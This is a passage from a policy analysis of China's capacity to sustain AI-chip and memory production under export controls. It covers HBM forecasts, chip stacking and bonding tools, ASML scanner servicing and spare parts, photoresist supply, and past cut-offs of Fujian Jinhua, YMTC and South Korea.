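Timing could explain most of the gap. Epoch AI treats each year's wafer forecast as a rate that CXMT reaches only in December, and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished accelerator. These assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. Downing's report supports the lower figure, and with yields of 20% to 30%, even 240,000 chips may be an overestimate.

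#### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

In the SemiAnalysis forecast, the number of wafers that CXMT starts for HBM each month grows quickly:

| End of year | HBM wafer starts a month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's output, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's. On these assumptions, Chinese HBM would support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, up from around 120,000 in 2026. The 2028 total would be slightly more than Huawei will produce this year using memory from all sources, but only about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028. The same chips would equal 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decoding.

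Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. It assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, six times as many as CXMT's forecast for 2028. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that Huawei's 2030 chip will get two to three times as much computing out of each gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI calls this one rough scenario. Other estimates put China's total at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would proportionally reduce the result to between 8 and 13 million H100-equivalents. More computing per gigabyte also requires more logic, so the shortage could move from CXMT's memory to SMIC's wafers.

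None of these forecasts explains where CXMT would get its machines. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* reports that new CXMT and YMTC factories should open around 2027, and that YMTC, until now a maker of storage chips, plans to use about half of its new plant for DRAM. But the analysis that AI Frontiers cites suggests that CXMT has enough equipment for HBM production only through 2026 or 2027. A forecast of twenty times as many wafers in three years therefore assumes continued imports or Chinese machines good enough to replace them.

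### Getting by with slower memory

Huawei can make useful AI chips without HBM, such as the Ascend 950PR. Its memory is probably close to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, which CXMT was already making in large volumes by early 2026. Half of Huawei's accelerators this year use this memory. A data centre can run prefill, the processing of the prompt, on 950PRs and save its 950DTs for work that needs more bandwidth. Nvidia also sells a chip suited to prefill, with the same memory speed.

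The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, so matching the rate at which one 910C reads data during decoding would take two 950PRs and software that divides the work well between them. H100-equivalents don't reflect this weakness, because a 950PR counts the same as a 950DT. Without the 950PR, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents instead of 880,000, so the workaround preserved much arithmetic capacity but less of the capacity to serve users.

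Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include another chip of this kind, but it could revise them if HBM stays scarce. Changes to AI models that reduce how often a chip has to read its memory would also help Huawei, although they would help Nvidia's customers too.

### Stacking logic as well as memory

Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of the processor's logic on top of another, because SMIC cannot print much denser circuits with its current lithography machines. Huawei first did this in part of its 2026 Kirin phone chip, and reports 54% more transistors in the same area. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is not planned until 2030.

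Phone chips are easier to start with because they are small and run cool. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Kirin die with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield only 12%. A folded chip needs two good dies, so about half of the Kirin pairs would work but only about 1% of the large ones. The Ascend 950's logic dies are about half the size of the large die, and the same calculation gives them a yield of 35%, so 12% of pairs would work. Huawei could avoid much of this waste by testing dies before bonding them, but it would still have to remove hundreds of watts of heat from the stack, compared with about 10 watts in a phone.

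LogicFolding could let Huawei get more computing from each stack of HBM, though it would not increase the supply of memory. A later version might place memory directly above the logic. Data now enters a logic die through its edges, so doubling the length of each side gives four times the area for computing but only twice the edge length for connections. Memory bonded to the whole face of the die would remove that limit. No Ascend chip will use LogicFolding before 2030, which is too late to help much with a memory shortage in 2027 or 2028.

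### The machines that do the stacking

LogicFolding also makes Huawei dependent on hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on two surfaces directly, because the solder bumps in today's HBM are too large and widely spaced to connect two layers of logic. Future generations of HBM will probably need hybrid bonding too. Faisal (2026) reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Huawei will present a memory design with five hybrid-bonded layers at a conference in February 2027. This shows that Huawei wants to use the technique for memory as well as logic, but not that it can produce the design in volume.

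Foreign companies supply most of the equipment for making these stacks, and China can still buy much of it. The table is based on Epoch AI's account of the export rules.

| Step | Leading foreign suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Cover Lam but not Tokyo Electron |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron | Yes |
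| Thinning the wafers | DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Limited |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic (Japan), KLA (US) | No |
| Gluing wafers to carriers | EV Group (Austria), SUSS MicroTec (Germany) | No |
| Bonding one wafer to another | EV Group | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

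The bonding machines are among the few advanced tools that suppliers' governments could still threaten to withhold. A ban would barely affect current HBM production, which uses solder, but it would hinder LogicFolding and later generations of memory. Existing controls apply mainly to making the vertical connections. Epoch AI expects these controls to matter most when Huawei tries to stack more than two layers.

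China is working on replacements. Tom's Hardware reported that Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason were developing tools to assemble HBM, and that China could make all of its HBM domestically in several years if they succeed. Naura's new bonding machine is designed for hybrid bonding, and Hwatsing makes polishing machines that prepare surfaces for it. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, so at least one Chinese company can run the process at scale. But storage chips are much easier to bond than AI logic because they tolerate defects and stay fairly cool.

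Chinese companies may also be stockpiling equipment. China accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in early 2025 and 45% by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Orders for Besi's hybrid bonders more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Some of these machines will go straight into new production lines, but every one that reaches China before a ban extends the time Chinese companies can manage without new imports.

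### Estimated buffer and substitution times

China lost its supply of Korean HBM in January 2025. Its buffer was enough for one and a half to two years and is now almost gone. Chinese producers will probably need three to four years from that date to replace the lost volume, which puts replacement between late 2027 and the end of 2028. The result would be a shortage of one to two and a half years, beginning about now. It could last longer if CXMT's yields stay near 25%, and smuggling could make it less severe.

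Matching the quality of foreign memory will take longer. Huawei's plans imply that by the end of 2028 its suppliers will offer memory between HBM3E and HBM4, while Samsung was already selling HBM4 in 2026. A country can break a compute limit with slower memory, so volume matters more than quality for enforcement.

The estimates for equipment are much less certain. If suppliers stopped selling all HBM machinery at the end of 2026, CXMT could probably keep expanding for up to a year with the equipment it has already bought. Its existing lines would run for longer, depending on spare parts. Chinese stacking tools might take three to five years to replace the foreign ones in volume, but this is little more than a guess based on how recently the Chinese tools appeared. The cutoff would not affect most of the HBM expected in 2027, but it would reduce the growth that is forecast for 2028 to 2030.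 The size of that reduction would also depend on the lithography machines that print the memory dies and on who keeps them running.

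## Servicing and spare parts for imported lithography machines

Most of the immersion scanners that print China's logic and memory dies come from ASML, whose engineers still help maintain them. If the Dutch government ordered those engineers to stop and halted shipments of spare parts, the machines would keep working for a while. Estimates range from about a year to many years, and nobody has tested them on a large fleet.

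### What keeps a scanner productive

A scanner shines laser light through a mask (a plate that carries the circuit pattern), and a lens shrinks the image onto one small field of the wafer. A stage then moves the wafer to the next field. Each new pattern has to land almost exactly on top of the earlier ones, and this accuracy is called overlay. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives an overlay of 2.5 nanometres for the NXT:1980i, the most common immersion model in China, when a wafer moves from one machine of this type to another.

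Heat, vibration and wear gradually push a scanner out of alignment, so it needs regular attention.

| What the scanner needs | Main supplier | Likely effect of going without |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the stages, lens and sensors | ASML engineers and factory staff | Overlay drifts |
| New parts for the laser | Cymer, ASML's Californian subsidiary | Unstable light, then a stoppage |
| Replacement lens elements | Zeiss (Germany) | Distorted patterns |
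| Replacement stages and sensors | ASML and its suppliers | Worse overlay, then a stoppage |
| Software updates and remote diagnosis | ASML | Slower repairs, no new corrections |

Overlay accuracy would probably degrade first. A scanner that has drifted still runs, so the factory would notice the drift as a fall in yield. Uptime would fall later, as parts broke and nobody could replace them.

Chinese factories are especially vulnerable to drift because they make up for the lack of EUV machines by exposing some layers several times. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner. Suppose twelve layers need three exposures each, or 36 in total. If each exposure is accurate enough for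 99.5% of chips, 83% of the chips survive all 36. If the figure falls to 98%, only 48% survive. A factory can limit the damage by using its best-aligned scanners for the critical layers and moving the others to coarser work.

Skilled engineers are as hard to replace as spare parts. ASML has roughly 10,000 support engineers working in its customers' factories worldwide, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). Each trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised, and much of what they know is not written down. One engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose, which would have stopped the whole machine if it had burst.

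### How many scanners China has

China has received about 343 immersion scanners since 2012, according to a Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimate reported in October in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026). WinFuture's breakdown lists 270 of the NXT:1980i, 22 of the newer NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i. The other 45 are presumably older models. The estimate counts deliveries, and nobody outside the industry knows how many of the machines still run, so @lithos_graphein's figure of 350 scanners in operation may be slightly high.

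A much larger number, roughly 1,400, comes from the Tom's Hardware story *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) and covers ASML machines of every kind in China. Most of those are not immersion scanners and matter less for AI chips. The 600 figure in the story's title also needed a correction. ASML explained that 600 was the number of DUV machines it wanted to be able to build each year for the whole world.

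The immersion fleet is young. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Chinese companies bought 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, together just over half the fleet. AEI also estimates about 90 immersion scanners for 2024, by applying China's 70% share of ASML's sales to the 129 that the company shipped worldwide. The 2025 figure is less certain, because TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a count of 95 DUV systems of all types imported that year, which would leave only six machines for all other models combined. One of the two numbers is probably wrong, or they count different things.

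Newer machines should need fewer replacement parts in the first years after servicing and parts are cut off, and some may not be in use yet. In September, Gerke reported in *China hortet ASML-Technik* that the ASML machines China had stockpiled were said to be enough for several years of expansion. A scanner still in storage could be installed later or taken apart for a complete set of spare parts.

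### What servicing the rules allow

The Dutch government still lets ASML service and repair machines in China, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The US government is stricter with American toolmakers and bars them from servicing their most advanced equipment there.

ASML's engineers are allowed to keep a scanner running, but Fudzilla, citing the Financial Times, reports that they cannot improve its overlay or raise its throughput by more than 1%.

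In August 2024, van Gerven, in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to service its best immersion scanners and supply parts for them. The licences were due to expire at the end of that year. Servicing was still going on in 2026, so the government must have either renewed the licences or applied the change narrowly. It may also have lacked the power to stop engineers' visits, because Dutch licences cover physical goods and not technical services, according to Lithos Graphien's *Lithography*, a 2024 article for ChinaTalk.

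New scanners have their own licensing rules. ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export the NXT:2000i and newer models since September 2023, and the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i since September 2024, according to ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage to Steal ASML*. The Dutch government can still approve individual sales.

A ban on spare parts would be harder to police than a ban on scanners. Bits&Chips argues that the Dutch government lacks the staff and expertise to vet every component of a lithography machine. In Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*, ASML said that the older, generic parts in question needed no licence. ASML is better placed than the government to enforce a ban because it knows where each of its scanners is. Lithos Graphien thought ASML could fairly easily separate parts for banned machines from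 parts for permitted ones, although most parts fit both. Some repair work may also move to China. Barnsley's *ASML to build reuse-and-repair centre in Beijing despite US-China tech tensions* describes a planned centre whose equipment and local staff might remain after a ban.

### Estimates of how long scanners would last

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, gives the shortest estimate. It quotes one unnamed expert who said that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months, and concludes that China's fleet would degrade significantly in a year without this servicing. AEI takes its six-month figure from CNAS, so it isn't independent evidence. Both publications call for a servicing ban.

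Lithos Graphien, who is probably the same engineer as @lithos_graphein, was less pessimistic about the machines. Immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance and much longer without a spare part. If deliveries of parts for the banned models had stopped at the end of 2024, the engineer expected those scanners to work "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", though all of them would eventually stop working.

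These estimates agree fairly well about how often a scanner needs maintenance, but there is more disagreement about who could provide it. CNAS says that only ASML can do the specialised maintenance, but Chinese factories have already hired others for more ambitious work. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, also relaying the Financial Times, says that independent engineers have fitted new wafer stages, optical elements and sensors. Some of the engineers used to work in the lithography industry, and some of the parts came from machines dismantled abroad.

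Engineers who can replace and calibrate a wafer stage can presumably do much of the routine maintenance. It is less clear whether they could maintain hundreds of scanners at once, or whether the second-hand market has enough parts. Tom's Hardware reported that by August 2026, Chinese factories were using the same engineers and grey-market parts to prepare for a servicing ban.

Factories could also strip some scanners for parts to repair others. If half of the working scanners still stopped each year, a fleet of 343 would shrink to 172 after one year, 86 after two and 43 after three. If 30% stopped each year, it would take six years to fall to about 40. Both rates are hypothetical. Stripping works badly if the same part wears out in every scanner, because the stopped scanners won't have a working copy of it.

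### AI chips need few of the scanners

Forty scanners could be enough to make China's AI accelerators. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million accelerators this year. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 logic dies the size of those in the Ascend 950. If 35% of them work, as Epoch AI's defect figures imply, each wafer yields about 50 good dies, enough for 25 accelerators with two dies each. Making 1.5 million accelerators of this type would take about 60,000 wafers a year.

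By AEI's figures, a wafer would need at most about 116 exposures, assuming that 12 of its 80 steps take four exposures each and the rest take one. The 60,000 wafers would therefore need at most about 7 million exposures. AEI calculates that one scanner running nonstop could make 2.4 million exposures a year. At half that rate, six scanners could do the work in a year.

Memory would take more scanners than logic. CXMT should reach 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, according to the SemiAnalysis forecast. Even if each memory wafer needed as many exposures as a logic wafer, 35 scanners could process them. Adding the scanners for logic brings the total to 41, or 12% of the fleet.

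This calculation overstates the need in one respect, because memory has fewer critical layers and simpler machines can print many of the coarse ones. But it also assumes that the remaining scanners keep their overlay accuracy, and that Beijing diverts them from production of phone chips, car chips and ordinary memory. AI production is also growing. On the same assumptions, the 100,000 HBM wafers a month forecast for 2028 would require 116 scanners for memory alone.

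If this is roughly right, a servicing ban would hurt China's wider chip industry years before it stopped AI chip production. It could still work as a threat, because the wider damage would be expensive. But at first it would do little to physically limit AI compute beyond slowing its growth.

### Whether ASML could switch the machines off

There is no public evidence that ASML can remotely disable its DUV scanners in China. Rumours of a "kill switch" concern EUV machines at TSMC in Taiwan. *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war* (pq-cybarg), an anonymous web page, repeats a report that a maintenance update could disable those machines if China invaded, but marks it as unconfirmed. ASML does not appear to have publicly confirmed the report.

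It would probably be easier to make a scanner less accurate. Lithos Graphien suggested in 2024 that ASML could send out an update that worsened its scanners' overlay, because much of the improvement in overlay had come from software, such as new correction algorithms. A later update could restore the original performance, which would suit a treaty because the supplier could lift the penalty once the other side complied.

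The suggestion was meant to help ASML keep its Chinese customers. It would have degraded the best models to an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, the limit in the export rules, but the NXT:1980i already has that overlay, and Chinese factories use it to make 7-nanometre chips. The change would have affected only the 28 better scanners. To reduce the output of AI chips, ASML would have to degrade the other 270 as well.

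Chinese factories could also refuse the update or disconnect their scanners from ASML's network. One reader of the ChinaTalk article objected that Chinese programmers could restore the lost performance. The US government seems to take that possibility seriously. AEI reports that in December 2024 the government restricted licences for software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning.

### What withdrawal would give Chinese toolmakers

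@lithos_graphein, an engineer, warns that a cut-off would let Chinese engineers take ASML's scanners apart. The warning applies most to a cut-off of servicing. If ASML had to leave, the factories would still own the machines, worth over $25 billion, and would need someone else to maintain them. @lithos_graphein expects that to be Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company building China's own immersion scanners.

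The engineer considers the data these scanners produce even more valuable than their parts. The factories that run the scanners cannot see this data, but ASML uses it to develop and improve its designs. A Chinese company with access to the data could build the scanner models that ASML is barred from selling to China. Export controls on lithography would then be useless, and no later policy could repair the damage.

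One objection is that Chinese engineers can already study the parts, since the independent technicians who install new stages and optics have to open the machines. Gilli and colleagues mention press reports that former ASML engineers helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype by studying older machines. The Dutch defence minister has accused China of using cyber espionage to steal ASML's technology. Asia Times describes a Chinese firm that took an ASML scanner apart, failed to put it back together and asked ASML for help, but the story comes from a single commentator's social media post and may not be true.

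Access to a lithography machine is also not enough to reproduce it. Gilli and colleagues argue that the hardest part of building one is getting thousands of components to work together without disturbing one another, which ASML and its suppliers learned to do through decades of testing and failure. Taking a machine apart can speed up work on individual components, but it cannot replace that experience. Their article is mainly about EUV machines, but they also say that China has not yet matched the immersion scanners of the late 2000s, even though its factories have had such machines for years.

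@lithos_graphein could answer that China failed because it lacked the data. But if the factories cannot read the data today, Chinese engineers would still have to get past whatever protects it after ASML left. The data would also describe scanners with Zeiss lenses and ASML stages. It might show a Chinese company what to measure and which faults to expect, but not how to polish a lens. @lithos_graphein also said that lithography has "no shortcuts", which seems inconsistent with the claim that one set of data would be one.

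The better China's engineers could maintain the scanners, the more they would learn and the less the ban would reduce output. In @lithos_graphein's worst case, they would keep most of the scanners running and learn a lot, and the ban would barely reduce output.

CNAS expects the extra repair work to slow China down, because China has few experienced lithography engineers and would have to choose between having them repair old machines and design new ones. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up the development of Chinese scanners. One possible reason is that a factory with reliable ASML machines can keep producing chips while it tests an unreliable Chinese one.

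@lithos_graphein is probably right that a permanent ban would speed up Chinese work on spare parts, since hundreds of idle scanners would create urgent demand for them. The claim that China would soon build complete scanners is much weaker. A temporary suspension might also do less damage. A factory that expected ASML to return would have reason not to let a competitor dismantle its machines, because ASML might refuse to support them afterwards.

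### Estimated buffer and substitution times

How long China could maintain output after a cut depends on which chips it wants to keep making. If it tried to maintain full production of every kind, it would probably begin to lose output between six months and two years after the cut. The lower figure is CNAS's maintenance interval, and the upper one allows for relatively new machines, stored parts and independent repairers. If it prioritized AI chips, the two failure rates used above suggest it could maintain the 2026 volume for three to six years.

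China could replace foreign servicing by supplying its own parts and technicians for its ASML scanners, or by building its own scanners. It should be able to take over routine maintenance first, perhaps within one or two years, because training takes about a year and some independent engineers already exist. Producing lenses and precision stages will take much longer, and Chinese scanners need them too.

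Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to mass-produce immersion scanners in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. But the best Chinese model is comparable to a 2008 ASML design, and Tom's Hardware reports that making chips below 10 nanometres would require a redesign and several more years. TrendForce cites a production target of about 20 scanners for 2027. At that rate, replacing the whole fleet would take 17 years, but replacing the 41 scanners that AI chips need would take only about two.

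| What China tries to maintain | Buffer time | Substitution time | Length of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips at full volume | 6 months to 2 years | 3 to 7 years | 1 to 6½ years |
| AI chips at 2026 volume, with priority | 3 to 6 years | 5 to 8 years | 0 to 5 years |

These ranges are rough judgements, and the substitution times assume that ASML's departure would not greatly speed up China's work on substitutes. They also assume a cut with little warning, but members of the US Congress have publicly discussed a servicing ban since introducing the MATCH Act in April 2026, so Chinese factories have already had eight months to stock up on parts.

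## Parts and chemicals for the rest of the factory, and what past cut-offs did

China makes a larger share of the other machines in a chip factory than it does of scanners. But those machines wear out parts that often come from abroad, and the factory uses up chemicals that come mainly from Japan. The United States cut off inputs like these to two Chinese memory makers, Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and YMTC in 2022, and Japan imposed milder restrictions on South Korea in 2019.

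### Parts for etching, deposition and inspection tools

An etching machine holds the wafer in a sealed chamber, which a vacuum pump empties. Valves and flow controllers then let in small, exact amounts of gas. Radio-frequency power from a generator turns the gas into a plasma, which eats away the parts of the wafer that photoresist doesn't cover. Deposition machines use many of the same parts to add material. The gas and plasma also damage the machine, so factories must keep replacing some of these parts. TechInsights' *Semiconductor Critical Subsystems and Components Market* puts the world market for pumps, valves, generators and similar subsystems at about $12 billion, with another $7 billion for critical components.

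Chinese companies have done better with complete machines than with the parts inside them. The research firm Yole Group estimates that China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025, and expects it to reach 39% by 2030. The Chinese industry association's count is higher, passing 40% in 2025 for etching and thin-film deposition, according to van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. Van Gerven also relays reports that Beijing now approves factory expansions only if at least half of the new equipment is Chinese. But the Chinese broker CITIC Securities called the localisation of key components "relatively low" in an April report, according to GMT8 Press' *CITIC Securities* (2026).

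A Chinese etching machine counts as domestic even if its pump and generator come from abroad, so figures for the share of machines made in China probably overstate the country's independence. If foreign governments banned parts as well as machines, Chinese toolmakers would struggle to build new machines just when chip factories needed them most. But many of these parts have ordinary industrial uses, so a ban on them would be even harder to police than one on scanner parts.

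China is weakest in inspection tools, which measure each layer and detect defects. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that China had no domestic alternative to machines from the American company KLA. A factory without inspection tools could still process wafers, but it would discover mistakes many steps later, after wasting more time and material. That would be especially expensive for SMIC because it uses repeated exposures to pattern a layer.

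### Photoresist

Chemical companies make a different photoresist for each wavelength of light. The oldest scanners use g-line and i-line resist. Newer ones use KrF and then ArF resist, named after the gases in the scanners' lasers, and immersion scanners need ArF. Japan has over 70% of the world photoresist market and 95% of the EUV part, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). The EUV share gives Japan no leverage over China, which has no EUV machines.

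| Input | Chinese self-sufficiency |
|---|---|
| All chipmaking machines | 23% in 2025 |
| Etching and deposition machines | Over 40% in 2025 (industry association) |
| Parts for chipmaking machines | "Relatively low" in 2026 |
| Advanced inspection machines | No equivalent to KLA's in early 2025 |
| g-line and i-line photoresist | Over 20% in early 2026 |
| KrF photoresist | About 5%, as reported in late 2025 |
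| All high-end photoresist | Under 5% in 2022 |

China aimed to reach 40% self-sufficiency by 2026, and will probably miss that target if it makes little more than 20% of even the simplest resists. Ma cites more hopeful sources at leading Chinese chipmakers, who see "significant progress" in domestic production. TrendForce (2026) reports that the Chinese company Nata can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year.

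Fifty tonnes could cover most of a year's AI chip production in China if none of it went to other chips. If each coating takes 3 grams of resist and each wafer needs 48 immersion exposures (twelve critical layers with four exposures each), the roughly 60,000 logic wafers in a year's supply of Huawei accelerators would need about 9 tonnes. On the same assumptions, a year of CXMT's HBM production, at 30,000 wafers a month, would need another 52 tonnes, or less if memory has fewer critical layers. The main problem may instead be getting the right resist for every layer, since a factory cannot finish a wafer without it. Nata's resist has to be good enough for 7-nanometre chips, and the coarser layers need KrF or i-line resist.

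Photoresist is also hard to stockpile. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) reports that it has a shelf life of only three to six months and that factories usually keep very little. A factory can enlarge its stock and use the oldest resist first, but even with ample warning it can't hold more than about six months' supply. When rumours spread in December 2025 that Japan had tightened controls on photoresist exports to China, Chinese factories could not have bought more than a year's supply, as Huawei did with HBM before the ban.

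Switching resists is slow even when the new one already exists. Goodman and colleagues describe how a chipmaker sends its requirements to a resist maker, tests samples and asks for changes to the most promising ones, which can take weeks or months. It then needs several more months to show that the resist works consistently at full production. Even a nominally identical resist from another supplier has to go through the whole process.

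He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by BCCCI, thinks a Japanese cut-off would only speed up Chinese production, and that China could import from South Korea in the meantime. Korean manufacturers mostly made resist for older processes in 2019, and at least one was a subsidiary of a Japanese company. The American company DuPont may be a better alternative, since it kept making resist for ArF light after it gave up on EUV. Japan's JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo also have factories in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe. The Japanese government would therefore need American help to cut off photoresist, and would need to control what Japanese companies sell from abroad.

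Japan's position in hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers, is less secure because Japan depends on China for the raw material. China mines over half of the world's acid-grade fluorspar, the mineral hydrogen fluoride is made from, and leads in producing the crude chemical. Japanese companies buy the crude chemical and purify it for use in advanced chips, so China would need to learn only the purification step.

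### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua was about to become one of China's first large producers of DRAM chips. It had begun trial production in a nearly complete $5.65 billion factory, according to the South China Morning Post. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) then added it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, effective 30 October 2018. The U.S. government had also accused Jinhua of stealing technology from Micron.

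Jinhua now needed a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and International Trade Compliance Update notes that the US government would normally refuse one. The order took effect a day after the announcement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) made an exception only for certain goods already in transit.

At the time, Jinhua had a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month and was a few months from its deadline to begin full-scale production of about 60,000. Bloomberg reported that Applied Materials staff left on the day of the announcement. KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers. Although ASML is Dutch, it withdrew within days and abandoned work on a second line. On 31 October, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC suspended the research that was supposed to give Jinhua its manufacturing process. China's Naura kept delivering equipment, but it could not replace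 all of these companies.

By early 2019, more than 200 of about 300 UMC engineers had gone home, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. Jinhua was running out of imported materials and expected to stop production by March, so its stock had lasted four or five months. Jinhua never became the national champion that Beijing had planned. Baptista named YMTC and CXMT as China's two leading memory makers in an August 2026 Reuters story.

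In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and CXMT to be forced out of the market. But the US government had still not put CXMT on the Entity List in early 2026, partly because of Japanese lobbying, according to AI Frontiers. CXMT kept buying foreign equipment and is now the most valuable company listed in mainland China or Hong Kong, as Nikkei Asia's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom* reports. Jinhua's placement on the Entity List was probably a large part of why the two companies fared so differently, although Jinhua also faced criminal charges and lost the partner that was developing its technology.

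### YMTC, 2022

YMTC makes NAND flash, memory that keeps data when the power is off. Unlike Jinhua, it already had a working factory and an advanced product when the United States cut it off. Under rules that took effect on 12 October 2022, American toolmakers needed a licence to sell it equipment for chips with 128 or more layers, or to support machines it already had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. On 15 December the US government added YMTC to the Entity List.

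Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing staff from YMTC in October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that YMTC could probably keep some lines running on stockpiled components (*US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*). The size of that stockpile is unknown.

Analysts expected YMTC to do badly. TrendForce originally forecast that YMTC's memory output would grow by 60% in 2023, but cut the forecast first to 18% and then to a 7% decline. It thought the company might leave the market for advanced flash by 2024 (*YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024*, 2022).

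YMTC's market share rose from under 1% in 2020 to more than 5%, but its growth faltered in the second half of 2023 because it could not buy the deposition and etching machines it needed to expand, according to TechInsights research cited by 3DTested. YMTC also cut jobs and equipment purchases during a worldwide slump in flash memory demand, so US controls do not explain all of its difficulties.

State-backed investors gave the company $7 billion, and it set out to build a production line with only Chinese equipment. According to Pan's *Tech war* (South China Morning Post, 2023), it asked suppliers to remove their logos from machines in case the US government punished them, and it worked with Chinese toolmakers on replacements for Lam's parts, including electrostatic chucks. By September 2024, Chinese machines were handling more of its main production steps, but it still relied on ASML and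 Lam for key tools (TechNode, 2024).

YMTC made its first profit in 2024. It had 11.8% of the world NAND market in 2025 and about 14% by the second quarter of 2026. Its two factories produce 200,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs*. In 2022 it made about 105,000, presumably also per month, according to a TrendForce figure reported by eeNews Europe. About 45% of YMTC's equipment is now Chinese. A third factory, due to begin operating at the end of 2026, gets more than half its equipment from Chinese suppliers.

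The company's revenue growth overstates its recovery. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, but the average price of its memory was 173% above the 2025 average. If prices in early 2025 were close to that average, higher prices account for a factor of 2.7, and higher volumes and better products account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

YMTC's factories ran at 98% of capacity in early 2026, according to it-daily's *YMTC Aims to Become the World's Largest NAND Manufacturer*, and this figure is more relevant to a servicing ban. Suppliers had equipped both factories largely with Western machines before the US put YMTC on the Entity List. More than three years after the American engineers left, YMTC could apparently find enough parts and skilled people to keep those machines working.

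A maker of AI chips would probably not recover as well. NAND manufacturers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which relies on etching and deposition, the steps in which Chinese toolmakers are strongest. NAND manufacturers also depend less on lithography than SMIC does.

### South Korea, 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced restrictions on exports of three chemicals to South Korea, and they took effect on 4 July (Dumas 2021, *Japan-South Korea's Rivalry*). The chemicals were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic for displays. Japan accused South Korea of weak controls on resale, but the two governments were also in a dispute over forced labour during Japanese colonial rule.

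Japan still allowed the exports, but its companies, which had been able to use bulk licences covering many shipments, now had to apply for a licence each time. Industry sources feared that each licence might take three months or more. In the first five months of 2019, South Korea got 92% of its photoresist, 94% of its fluorinated polyimide and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to The Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*. Korea imported only about $34 million worth of these chemicals a month and used them to make chips and displays that it exported for $8.4 billion.

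Korean companies tried to stockpile chemicals, and Samsung asked its suppliers to hold three months' worth. Photoresist imports from Japan rose to $45 million in July, from a monthly average of $25 million in 2018, but the extra $20 million was less than a month of normal imports. Hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell from an average of $5.6 million a month to under $1 million in July and almost nothing in August.

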